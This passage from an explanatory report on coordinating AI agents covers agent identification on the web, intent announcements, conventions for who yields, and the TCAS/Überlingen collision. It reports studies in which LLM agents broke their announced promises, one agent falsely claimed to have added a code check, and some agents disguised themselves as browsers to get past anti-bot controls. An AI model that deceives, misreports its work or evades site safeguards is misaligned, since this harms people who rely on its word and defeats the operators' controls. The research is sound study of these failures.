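| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests (a programming library's default name) | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% | 4.1% |

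OpenAI's systems call themselves ChatGPT-User when they fetch a page for a user. About one site in five refused a client with that name but served an otherwise identical client that called itself Chrome. Of the refusals aimed at AI names, 98.6% recurred four or five days later. Sites refused Googlebot and a common programming library about as often, so the refusals were not specific to AI.

Sites behind two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused any bot, with 32% refusing the unknown bot and 45% refusing ChatGPT-User. Only 0.9% of sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot, but 27% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule that targets AI bots by name. Of the refusals aimed at agents fetching pages for users, 88% came from sites that had not excluded those agents in robots.txt, the file that tells bots which pages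 to avoid.

A refusal can also mislead the user. Chen and colleagues had six open-weight models answer questions using what the agent had received from 38 of the refused pages, which was only an error or block notice. These answers differed materially from answers based on the Chrome version 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers based on two Chrome versions of the same page differed from each other.

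Only four sites served text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, sent a page containing a bank's sponsored copy to requests made under every AI name, and sent the normal page to browsers and Googlebot.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether sites were blocking Claude-User itself or only clients that used its name without proof. They picked 180 pages that had refused their own client under that name and requested them through Anthropic's real fetcher, which sent the same name from a network address that Anthropic publishes. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages. It skipped another 14% in keeping with robots.txt or similar opt-outs, and the sites blocked only 2%.

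This is good evidence that many sites refuse suspected impostors and admit the real agent. It is weaker evidence for Web Bot Auth, because sites probably identified the agent by its address, not by a signature. Anthropic's fetcher also ran on different software, which may have helped it. The result comes from one company and 180 pages, and sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. A direct test would send requests under a little-known name from an ordinary address, with and without a signature.

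The 21% figure is also limited, because it covers one week and most of the requests came from a single campus network. On the home pages of a smaller sample of sites, the refusal rate for ChatGPT-User was lower, at 16% when requests came from a home connection and 12% when they came from an Australian data centre. Among less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and 1 million, 8% to 11% refused the agents that fetch pages for users. Chen and colleagues could not send requests as a verified agent except through that one fetcher, so they would have missed most pages altered only for verified agents.

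*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for shops. The researchers visited 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients, using a bot and an automated browser, both openly declared. Neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers did not test an undeclared browser for comparison, so some of these sites may have been unreadable for reasons unrelated to the declaration.

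### What an honest name costs

An agent can usually get more pages by pretending to be a browser. When Chen and colleagues' simple client called itself Chrome instead of using its AI name, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Most of the rest came from sites that also refuse software that calls itself Chrome but is not a full browser. In a full browser, where only its name could reveal that it was an agent, the agent lost access to 19% of the sites when it declared itself ChatGPT-User.

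Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring an agent's identity has little downside for vendors with their own address ranges and a large one for everyone else, including agents built on open frameworks. That overstates the downside for a small operator, because an honest one would give its agent its own name rather than call it ChatGPT-User. The closest match in the study is the unknown research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. Refusals may rise if the agent becomes well known before it can prove its name, since sites most often refused names they recognised. Developers who leave a programming library's default name in place also face many refusals.

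Agents that identify themselves honestly are refused much less often when they can prove their identity. If the 77% result held for all the sites that refused Claude-User, the refusal rate would fall from 17.7% to about 4%, and most of the remaining refusals would be pages the fetcher itself declined. A signature may help a newcomer less, because it proves only that the agent belongs to an address the site doesn't recognize, and a site that admits only agents on an approved list will still refuse it.

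An agent that proves its identity gets at best the same pages as one that passes for a browser. An operator that cares only about access has no reason to sign its agent's requests unless sites give signed agents something extra, the law requires disclosure, or sites get better at detecting disguised agents. Some operators already respond to this incentive. Staufer and colleagues found that Browser Use, one of the 30 agents in their index, advertises that it gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". US law on this is unsettled. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it in the User-Agent string.

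Many agents can avoid the choice because they work inside the user's own browser or app. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services and businesses that such an agent may look exactly like a logged-in customer to the site.

### Linking a person's activities

The main objection to agent identifiers is that they could also identify the people behind the agents. Flanagan worries that services could use them to connect a person's activities in different parts of life, much as advertisers track people from site to site. An agent's requests may reveal more than browsing does, because they can include a task's purpose and limits. An airline that sees someone browse flights learns that they may travel, but an agent's request could also reveal that they have a medical condition and are going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

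Web Bot Auth's designers reply that it identifies the service, not the user. They advise operators to tie keys to a company or a role, because a key that belongs to one person would make that person trackable. How well this protects users depends on how many of them share the key. If a hosted assistant signs for ten million users with one key, a site learns only that a visitor is one of the ten million. But if someone runs a private agent from their own domain, every site that checks the signature can recognise that person, and the sites can share their records.

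Changing keys often would not help, because the directory's address is the identifier and stays the same. Meunier and Major recommend avoiding long-lived identifiers where possible, but their first objective is to let a site recognize a returning party. These aims conflict for someone running their own agent.

Site operators want to know more about the user behind an agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that servers see only the intermediary when an agent acts for someone. If one of an assistant's users floods a shop with fake orders, the shop may have to choose between blocking the whole assistant and putting up with the abuse. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. How much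 privacy a user loses through any such code depends on how the agent's operator computes it. If a user has the same code everywhere, sites can match their records of that user. If the operator includes each site's name in the calculation, a site can still block a repeat offender but cannot match its codes with another site's.

Flanagan also argues that a site often doesn't need to know who someone is. It may need only evidence that the agent has permission for a particular action, which the agent can in principle provide without naming the person who gave permission.

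### Limiting agents without naming them

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a site to limit how much each agent does without learning which agent it is or who runs it. In this scheme, an organisation called an anchor vets agents against a published policy, which might require an operator to be a registered company, hold a domain name or pay $100. The anchor gives each agent that passes a signed digital statement called an endorsement.

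When the agent first visits a site, it proves to the site's moderator (a service that the site runs or works with) that it holds an endorsement, without showing the endorsement itself. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing anything more. The moderator learns which anchor vetted the agent, and that the agent has not already used this endorsement there in the current time window. The moderator then issues a credential valid for a set number of requests, so the agent does not need a slow, compute-intensive proof for each one.

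To stop an agent from collecting several credentials with one endorsement, the proof contains a code tied to the moderator's domain name and the time window. If the agent tries again with the same moderator in the same window, it produces the same code, and the moderator can refuse. Different moderators receive different codes, so they cannot use the codes to tell that they met the same agent.

Suppose a site allows each endorsed agent 1,000 requests a day. To make 10,000 a day, an agent needs ten endorsements, which cost $1,000 if the anchor charges $100 each. If registration is free and the checks are weak, the limit has almost no effect. The limit also applies separately at each moderator, so two operators can evade it by dividing the sites between them and sharing what they collect.

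Anonymity rules out some of what Web Bot Auth makes possible. A site can't keep a list of approved or banned agents, audit what a particular agent did, or give one agent a higher limit than others from the same anchor. If an agent tries stolen passwords on many accounts, the site will find it harder to link the attempts to one agent. The anchor has to judge conduct instead, although it doesn't see which sites its agents visit.

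An agent is anonymous only among others with the same anchor, and its network address or behaviour may still identify it. A dishonest anchor could also make agents distinguishable by giving each one a different key. Rescorla and Barnes suggest publishing keys in a way that lets outsiders check for this.

Partial adoption is also a problem here, because an agent needs an anchor that the site accepts. Rescorla and Barnes would prefer a small number of anchors, or many that follow a few common policies, so that a handful of endorsements works nearly everywhere. They expect agents to ignore a small site that accepts only itself as an anchor, whereas a large CDN could probably get them to register. This would give even more influence to the companies that already handle most refusals.

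The proposal is at a much earlier stage than Web Bot Auth. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has had no significant security analysis. They also point out that in the protocol they build on, the code that detects reuse doesn't appear to include the moderator's identity, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

The two approaches suit different kinds of visit. A news site that mainly needs to avoid overload can limit anonymous readers without identifying them. A shop that accepts a $900 order needs to know whom to hold responsible if the order was a mistake, which an anonymous credential does not reveal. Loosemore recommends that services also control such actions directly, through measures such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. These controls work even when the agent has no identification.

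## Announcing intentions before acting

A website can check an agent's signature to identify who sent a request, but the signature doesn't show what the agent will do next. Agents can announce that in an intent message. In MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for agents with different principals, the message contains an objective, a scope (the files or other resources the agent will touch), a priority and an expiry time. The agent can also include the information it based the plan on.

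An intent message describes what an agent plans to do, while a state report describes its current state, such as the position that an aircraft broadcasts. Other pilots can predict where an aircraft will go in the next half minute from its position and speed, because it has to fly through the space between one position and the next. A coding agent that is editing one file can open any other file next, so its current state is a poor predictor of where it will conflict with other agents. State reports are easier to check, though, because anyone with access can look at a file to see whether an agent has changed it. Nobody can check whether an agent will follow its plan until it acts.

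*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested messages that fully described finished code changes, but notes that agents still working may have only a plan or an unfinished patch to share.

### From announcement to detected overlap

Qian and colleagues ran the Alice and Bob encounter with two Claude agents and a small web application:

1. Each agent registered with MPAC's coordinator, which rejects all other messages from an agent that has not registered.
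2. Alice's agent announced its bug fix and Bob's announced its tidying of the login code, each listing the files it would change.
3. The coordinator compared the scopes, found the two shared files and sent both agents a conflict report.
4. Each agent replied with its position. Alice's asked to go first because its fix closed a security hole, and Bob's agreed to wait.
5. Alice's agent submitted its change with fingerprints of the files before and after the edit. Bob's then submitted work based on the old files. The coordinator noticed the outdated fingerprints and rejected it, so Bob's agent redid its work on top of Alice's.

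MPAC's coordinator can detect an overlap between two agents' work only if both have declared the scopes involved. If Alice's fix breaks another file that calls the changed code, and she didn't list that file, the coordinator can't detect an overlap there. In this run the coordinator held the files itself, but in an ordinary repository a non-participant could edit them without registering. MPAC can freeze contested files when a dispute drags on, but the freeze stops only participants from editing them.

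The main performance test had three agents review a change that affected three modules. When they took turns and a person mediated, the job took 131.76 seconds, including 68.65 seconds of waiting and rework. With MPAC it took 27.38 seconds, and the agents' combined waiting and rework fell to 3.02 seconds. Qian and colleagues stress that this was a single run. The comparison may also overstate the protocol's benefit, because three agents working in parallel with no protocol would also have finished much sooner than three taking turns. The test did not measure the quality of the reviews.

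Mediratta and colleagues provide a better test of whether announcements prevent clashes. In their experiment, announcing helped, but only a little when the edits were incompatible. In one version, agents had to announce each intended change and settle it with the other agent before continuing. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents did this through a shared file, they satisfied both tasks in 22% of the pairs with incompatible edits, compared with 16% for agents unaware of each other. In pairs that only had to agree on an interface, the figures were 71% and 57%. Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, the average rose from 19% to 27% for incompatible edits and from 53% to 64% for interfaces. Only telling these agents that another agent was at work left the figure for incompatible edits at 19%.

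The content and timing of the message also matter. In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues found merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs in which an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% of other runs. Agents also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. Agents that plan early may be better at the task, although the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. Agents use such messages to agree on where each will edit, but they often don't discuss what the code will do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

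### Announcing how a choice would change

In the Ripple Effect Protocol (REP), agents also announce how their decisions would change if conditions changed. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) calls these statements sensitivities. For example, a firm might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. The supplier can then prepare for a change before the next order arrives.

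In each round, an agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities and sends its own. Software running beside the agent combines the neighbours' sensitivities and adjusts a few coordination variables, such as a target stock level, which guide the agent's next decision:

θ(next round) = θ(this round) − η*g*

Here θ stands for the coordination variables, *g* for the combined signal from the neighbours and η for the size of the adjustment. If the sensitivities are written in ordinary language, a language model works out *g*. When the whole group has to agree on one value, REP takes the median of the agents' values, so a few extreme values have little influence.

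Chopra and colleagues tested REP in three settings, using Claude 3 Haiku, a very old model:

- In the Beer Game, four firms in a supply chain order stock from one another, and small changes in demand tend to grow into large swings. After customer demand doubled, REP cut total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, or 41.8%.
- In movie scheduling, 20 agents try to agree on a time and price while talking only to their neighbours. Agreement reached 70–75% with REP and never passed 35% without it.
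- In Fishbanks, 12 fishing companies share a stock of fish that they can easily exhaust. REP improved a measure of the fish population by 28.9% and a sustainability index by 25.2%.

The paper's headline claim is a gain of 41–100% over A2A. The 41% matches the Beer Game result and the 100% matches a doubling of agreement from 35% to 70%, but the Fishbanks gains fall below this range. In the A2A baseline, agents exchange decisions and free-form reasons, as the Agent2Agent protocol allows, so REP outperformed agents that were already communicating.

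In every run of these tests, either all the agents used REP or none did. Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents are cooperative and report their sensitivities honestly. The results therefore show what REP can do at full adoption, but they don't measure its value when only 50% of agents use it.

A later Fishbanks experiment gives some reason to worry about partial adoption. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes six greedy agents that fished for 35 rounds. With or without REP, they soon cut the fish population from about 2,500 to under 200. With REP, the population then recovered to 701 and the companies earned $44,100. Without REP, it stayed at 29 and they earned $25,324. In the runs without REP, a single agent that fished heavily during a fragile recovery could push the population back towards collapse. One agent that doesn't use REP might do the same in a group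 where the other five do.

### Ten agents and six places

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) shows what partial adoption can do in a simpler model, where agents repeatedly decide, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a limited resource such as computing power. If requests exceed capacity, the system overloads. In the baseline, each agent makes a request with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With ten agents and six units, that probability is 60%, and the system overloads in 38% of rounds.

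In groups of three or four, smaller language models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, whereas random requests would have done so in 26% to 31%. Agents that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time. The models tested are old, and the comparison between sizes was not fully controlled, but the same problem could still arise among similar agents that cannot communicate.

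Suppose that some of the ten agents announce their requests and listen to one another's, while each silent agent keeps asking at random in 60% of rounds. The announcers take turns, so they control how many of them ask in each round. They could take their fair share of the places, which is three for five announcers, alternating between the two nearest whole numbers when the share is not a whole number. Or, more cautiously, they could leave a place free for every silent agent.

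| Announcers | Silent agents | Overload, announcers take fair share | Overload, announcers leave room | How often each announcer gets a place when leaving room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 38% | 38% | – |
| 2 | 8 | 37% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 34% | 0% | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 29% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Agents that announce their intentions and take only their fair share barely reduce overload until almost all agents do the same. They avoid colliding with one another but leave no spare capacity, so a few extra requests from silent agents still overload the system.

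Leaving room for the silent agents prevents every overload once four agents announce, because the six silent agents then fit even if they all ask. But with four announcers, none of them ever gets a place, and with six, each gets one in a third of rounds, while silent agents still get theirs in 60%. Some capacity is also wasted. When six agents announce, the four silent agents use an average of 2.4 of their four reserved places. The announcers also need to know how many silent agents there are, which they cannot learn from an announcement protocol.

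### When others can believe an announcement

This section has so far assumed that agents announce their intentions honestly. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the theory, which holds that such messages can be informative when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned, and that a reputation built over repeated dealings can also make them credible. But it is always possible that everyone ignores the messages, so nobody has a reason to make them informative.

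An agent has a reason to break its word if, when all the others keep theirs, it can get a higher payoff by lying than by being honest. Suppose a place is worth $10, an overload costs everyone who asked $5, and staying away pays nothing. If six agents announce that they will ask and four that they will stay away, nobody gains by lying. An agent that said it would ask but stayed away would give up $10, and one that said it would stay away but asked would cause an overload and lose $5.

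The difficulty comes earlier, in choosing which six of the ten agents will ask. Each agent benefits if the others stay away, so each has a reason to announce that it will ask. The announcements then carry no information, and the agents need a priority rule. An agent that isn't sure it will need a place also has a reason to claim one just in case.

Experiments with language models fit this theory only partly. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six one-shot games and told them to maximise their payoffs. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain while hurting it. Since the models had not chosen the promises and faced no penalty, these rates are a poor estimate of how often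 a deployed agent would break promises it made itself.

In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. In a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcements, and GPT-5.2 did so in 15.3% of cases. In a game where diners split the bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, GPT-5.2 did so in 96.7% of cases. The theory predicts this, but Llama-4-Maverick also acted against its announcements in 98.6% of cases in a game about avoiding a crowded bar, and that game closely resembles the shared-resource example.

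Repeated play led some models to break fewer of their announcements. In the diners' game, Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%, while GPT-5.2's stayed above 90%. A single Llama agent did poorly by acting on the announcements of four GPT-5.2 agents, earning 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37 each. The differences between models were small in the crowded-bar game.

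An agent can also fail to do what it announced even when it has every reason to follow through. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later said it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have known, because the two worked on separate copies. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs and attributed 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments. In another 42%, an agent announced its plans clearly but its partner didn't take them into account.

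### Agents that listen and stay silent

An honest announcement helps anyone who hears it, including agents that never announce anything. By contrast, an aircraft that can broadcast its position (ADS-B Out) but not receive other broadcasts (ADS-B In) informs others but learns nothing from them.

In the shared-resource example, suppose all ten agents announce and each gets a place in 60% of rounds. If one goes silent but keeps listening, and the other nine leave room for it, it can take a place every round, and each of the nine then gets a place in 56% of rounds. Other agents gain by doing the same, until six silent agents hold all six places and the four remaining announcers get none.

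At that point the system never overloads, but the announcers have no reason to continue. If all four go back to asking at random in 60% of rounds while the others ask in every round, the system overloads in 97% of rounds, far more often than if nobody had announced.

A similar problem arises in markets, where a buying agent that announces a large order gives a silent listener time to buy the goods first and resell them at a higher price.

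### Commitments, deposits and restricted disclosure

One remedy for false announcements is to make them binding. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts an agent's session declares its objective, the resources it may use, the actions it may take, and anything it must not touch. The system can then block actions outside the declaration, or allow them and record the deviation. MPAC has a stricter mode in which an agent needs the coordinator's approval before making a change.

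Blocking cannot make an agent do what it promised, such as adding the missing check. *AECP* (2026), a protocol for coding agents, therefore compares what agents have implemented with their recorded commitments. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026), which proposes a shared record of intentions for industry, leaves that comparison to later work. All these methods need someone who controls the resource or can inspect the result. A repository's host can do both, but nobody can do so for every shop an agent might visit.

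Where blocking is impractical, a deposit that agents forfeit if caught lying can make lying unprofitable. The deposit times the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from lying. If a false announcement gains an agent $10 and is detected half the time, the deposit must be more than $20. An operator with 1,000 active agents would then have over $20,000 tied up, which may keep small operators out. Someone also has to hold the money and judge disputes. Agents sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so the rules also have to cover withdrawn announcements. If agents can withdraw for free, they can still claim places just in case. If they forfeit the deposit by withdrawing, cautious operators may not announce at all.

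Silent listeners call for a different remedy, which is to disclose intentions only to other participants. Registration alone does not ensure this. In MPAC's least secure setting, which requires no credentials, an agent could join, listen and then act outside the protocol. A stricter rule would show an agent other agents' plans for a resource only after it had declared its own. But this would also shut out honest non-participants that would have used the information to keep out of the way. A protocol that had some benefit when only one side took part would then help only when both did.

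When a clash would hurt both sides, an agent should publish its plan even to agents that don't announce theirs. If Bob's agent reads Alice's plan and avoids her files without announcing anything itself, Alice still benefits. A buyer competing for scarce goods has more reason to restrict who sees its plan. Agents can also publish part of a plan, such as which resource they will use and when, but not the price they would pay. However, the less they reveal, the less others can do to avoid them. In CooperBench, runs with more specific messages had fewer conflicts.

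## Deciding who gives way

An announcement can reveal that two agents' plans clash, but one agent still has to give way. Suppose agents A and B both need the last free hour on a shared test machine. An agent that has the machine to itself gains $10, and an agent that gives way gains nothing. If both start their jobs, both jobs fail and each agent loses $30 of work. The table shows A's result first, then B's.

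| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −$30, −$30 | $10, $0 |
| A yields | $0, $10 | $0, $0 |

Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two outcomes are stable, one in which only A insists and one in which only B does, but each agent prefers the one in which it insists, and neither knows what the other will choose. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. If two identical agents choose at random, the only stable pattern is for each to insist in a quarter of meetings. They then clash 6% of the time, leave the machine idle 56% of the time and gain nothing on average.

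A shared convention solves the problem. Suppose both agents know that the one with the lower ID number goes first. Only one then insists at each meeting, so they never clash, and each gains $5 on average if it has the lower number half the time. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because the agent with the lower number gains $10 by insisting and the other would lose $30 if it insisted too. The rule can be arbitrary, as long as both agents can apply it and it always selects exactly one of them to go first.

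### Conventions that conflict

Suppose A goes by the lower number and B goes by who asked first. Both rules are sensible, but if they are unrelated, both agents insist in a quarter of their meetings, four times the clash rate of random choice. Each agent then loses $5 per meeting on average.

Hammond and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving experiment with language models. A driver trained on American rules and one trained on Indian rules usually failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. GPT-4 wrote the training examples from each country's rules, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In each test, the emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene to both drivers, and each driver chose a move such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A test counted as a failure if the two moves conflicted and blocked the emergency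 vehicle.

Neither driver stood to gain at the other's expense, so conflicting interests can't explain the failures. Two copies of the model without this training rarely failed, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues caution that the test was simple, with no complex sensors or continuous steering. The drivers also couldn't exchange messages, and one message naming a side might have prevented most of the failures. Drivers who can't talk can use a signal that both see, such as a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other. Game theorists call such a signal a correlation device.

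### How TCAS assigns directions

TCAS II, the version of TCAS that gives pilots climb and descend instructions, combines a message with an arbitrary rule. A booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) describe what happens when both aircraft have it:

1. **Detection.** TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. Two airliners six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds.
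2. **Choice of direction.** TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough room.
3. **Message.** The aircraft that chooses first sends the other a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and repeats it at least once a second. Each system checks for such a message before it chooses. If one has arrived, it picks the opposite direction.
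4. **Tie-break.** If both aircraft choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches. The address is a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft.

The two systems usually detect the danger at slightly different moments, so the message alone settles most encounters. Katz and colleagues simplify this by describing the aircraft with the lower address as a leader that always chooses first.

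The address also determines which aircraft can change the plan later. If the first instructions stop working, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse direction once, and the other must then reverse too. If either could reverse at will, both might do so at the same time and end up on a collision course again.

Opposite directions always make sense when aircraft climb or descend to avoid each other, but turns are harder to coordinate. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way (both to the right, for example), while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. The version of ACAS X for large drones therefore looks up the message to send in a separate table. Coding agents need similar distinctions. When two agents are editing the same lines, one should work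 while the other waits, but when they are agreeing on an interface, they have to make the same choice.

Pilots using TCAS have little reason to care which of them climbs, but many AI agents gain or lose depending on which one gives way. If two agents compete for a $10 prize and the lower permanent ID always wins, operators will try to register low numbers. A fairer rule would combine the two IDs with something that neither operator controls, such as a random number published after both agents have made their requests.

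### When only one aircraft has TCAS

If the other aircraft has no TCAS, no message arrives and TCAS chooses its direction from the geometry alone. One aircraft has to do all the avoiding, so the protection is weaker than when both have TCAS, but still substantial. This still requires the other aircraft to have a transponder that reports its altitude. Without altitude reports, TCAS can at most warn the pilot that traffic is near.

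The remaining danger is that the other pilot, who doesn't know the plan, turns into the escape path. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, analysed this as a game against an opponent who decides independently. They counted a manoeuvre as safe only if it avoided every position the other aircraft could reach. They proved that, under stated conditions, the equipped aircraft always has a safe manoeuvre. The proofs require a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because nothing can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

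Software agents often have no such limit. An airliner needs seconds to change altitude, but an agent can overwrite a file in milliseconds, before a participant can react. A participant can get a comparable guarantee only if something restricts the other agent, such as a mandatory delay between requesting a change and making it.

### The Überlingen collision

TCAS fails if one crew follows a different authority, even when both aircraft have it. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

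The aviation journalist David Learmount reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within seven seconds. During the descent, TCAS told them to climb, but they kept descending. The controller repeated the order seven seconds after that TCAS instruction. TCAS told them to climb faster 28 seconds after its first instruction, and they ignored that too. Meanwhile, TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they obeyed at once.

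Either plan would probably have worked alone. TCAS had sent the aircraft in opposite directions, and the controller's order would have taken the Tupolev below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. TCAS takes no account of controllers' instructions, and the Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller what TCAS had advised. The official investigation criticised every party except the Boeing's crew, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A participant that follows a protocol correctly can still be hit by another that has the same equipment but does not follow it.

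The FAA now tells pilots to follow TCAS if it disagrees with a controller. Once a crew has reported a TCAS instruction, the controller must not contradict it. Engineers also changed the TCAS software to allow more reversals of its instructions when both aircraft are climbing or descending together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) traces this change to a 2004 proposal, which followed European findings that TCAS reversed its instructions poorly when one aircraft did not follow them.

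EUROCONTROL analysed radar data from the late 2010s and found that pilots had correctly followed only about 55% of first TCAS instructions after 12 seconds. Other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. The 55% figure is far below the 90% response rate in the earlier European safety study, probably in part because the newer analysis counts weak or excessive responses as failures. TCAS was also out of service on 1.4% of flights.

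AI agents may face the same conflict of authority whenever a person can override a protocol. Suppose a coordinator tells Alice's agent to wait while Bob's agent edits a file, and Alice, unaware of this, tells her agent to finish immediately. The agent's operator should decide in advance which instruction the agent should follow. If Alice's instruction takes priority, her agent should tell the coordinator before it acts, because Bob's agent is relying on it to wait.

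### Yielding to agents that ignore the rule

A participant also has to decide what to do when the other agent follows no convention. The table compares five ways of dealing with B in the test machine example, assuming B always insists.

| How A or the machine's owner deals with B | Clashes | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always yields | 0% | $0 | $10 |
| A never yields | 100% | −$30 | −$30 |
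| A insists at random in 30% of meetings | 30% | −$9 | −$2 |
| A yields, and B has a one-in-three chance of a $40 penalty | 0% | $0 | −$3 |
| A lock gives the machine to one of them at random | 0% | $5 | $5 |

Always yielding is safe but lets other agents exploit participants. If participants share the machine fairly among themselves and yield to everyone else, a participant averages $4.50 per meeting at 90% adoption, while an agent that always insists averages $6. At 50% adoption, the participant averages $2.50 and the insisting agent loses an average of $10, because half its meetings are with other insisting agents. An agent earns more by insisting than by participating only if adoption exceeds about 86%.

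A non-participant that can recognise participants does better still, because it can insist against them and choose at random against everyone else. This earns it twice as much as a participant at any level of adoption. An ID that shows which protocol an agent follows therefore lets non-participants identify the agents that will back down.

Never yielding is safe only if the other agents yield. A reputation for never yielding might persuade an agent that weighs the consequences to give way, but a script that doesn't weigh them would proceed anyway.

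Random yielding is meant to make insisting unprofitable while avoiding most clashes. Here A has to insist in more than a quarter of meetings. In general, the threshold is the value of the prize divided by the prize plus the loss from a clash. If a clash cost each agent $990, insisting 1% of the time would be enough. But if B never learns and keeps insisting, A loses an average of $7.50 per meeting at the threshold in the first case and $9.90 in the second. A loses nearly the full value of the prize just to deny B a profit, and the clashes may also harm other people. This could make sense in repeated, low-stakes dealings with an agent that adapts, but it is hard to justify where a clash could injure someone or destroy data.

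If B can be penalised later, A can yield every time and someone else can take away B's gain. The penalty multiplied by the chance of B receiving it must exceed $10, the same condition as for deposits on announcements. Someone must also identify B, report it and prove what it did. Even then, the penalty works only if B or its operator changes its behaviour in response.

### Locks, queues and gateways

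The owner of a shared environment can prevent the clash whatever the agents do. A lock lets only one agent at a time use or change a resource. A queue serves requests in order. A gateway checks every request and rejects those that break a rule. If the test machine has a lock, only one job starts even if both agents insist, so they can't each lose $30. These controls work even if no agent has adopted a convention, and they don't depend on goodwill or honest announcements.

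These controls cover only actions that pass through them. A lock on a file in the shared repository doesn't stop an agent from editing a private copy, and it doesn't detect incompatible changes to different files.

An agent may crash while holding a lock, so locks need a time limit. Two agents can also block each other forever if each has locked a file the other needs. Programmers usually prevent this by making every agent lock files in the same order.

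If a queue treats every agent equally, an operator can still take more than its share by sending fifty agents to wait in it. A limit per operator would stop this, but the queue's owner would need to know which operator runs each agent. With that information, the owner could also serve participants first, which would give others a reason to join.

### An experiment with enforced rules

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared blocking harmful actions with punishing them afterwards. They have a stake in the result because two of them designed CoordX, the protocol they tested, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses before each study and published the data from all 79 main runs.

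In each run, ten agents lived in a simulated town for two or three simulated days. They had 39 tools, four of which were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All the agents ran on a Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier simulation with a different Grok model had turned especially violent. The profile of one character, Anchor, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". CoordX recorded every action as a signed entry in a shared record, and a rule could block an entry before the action took effect.

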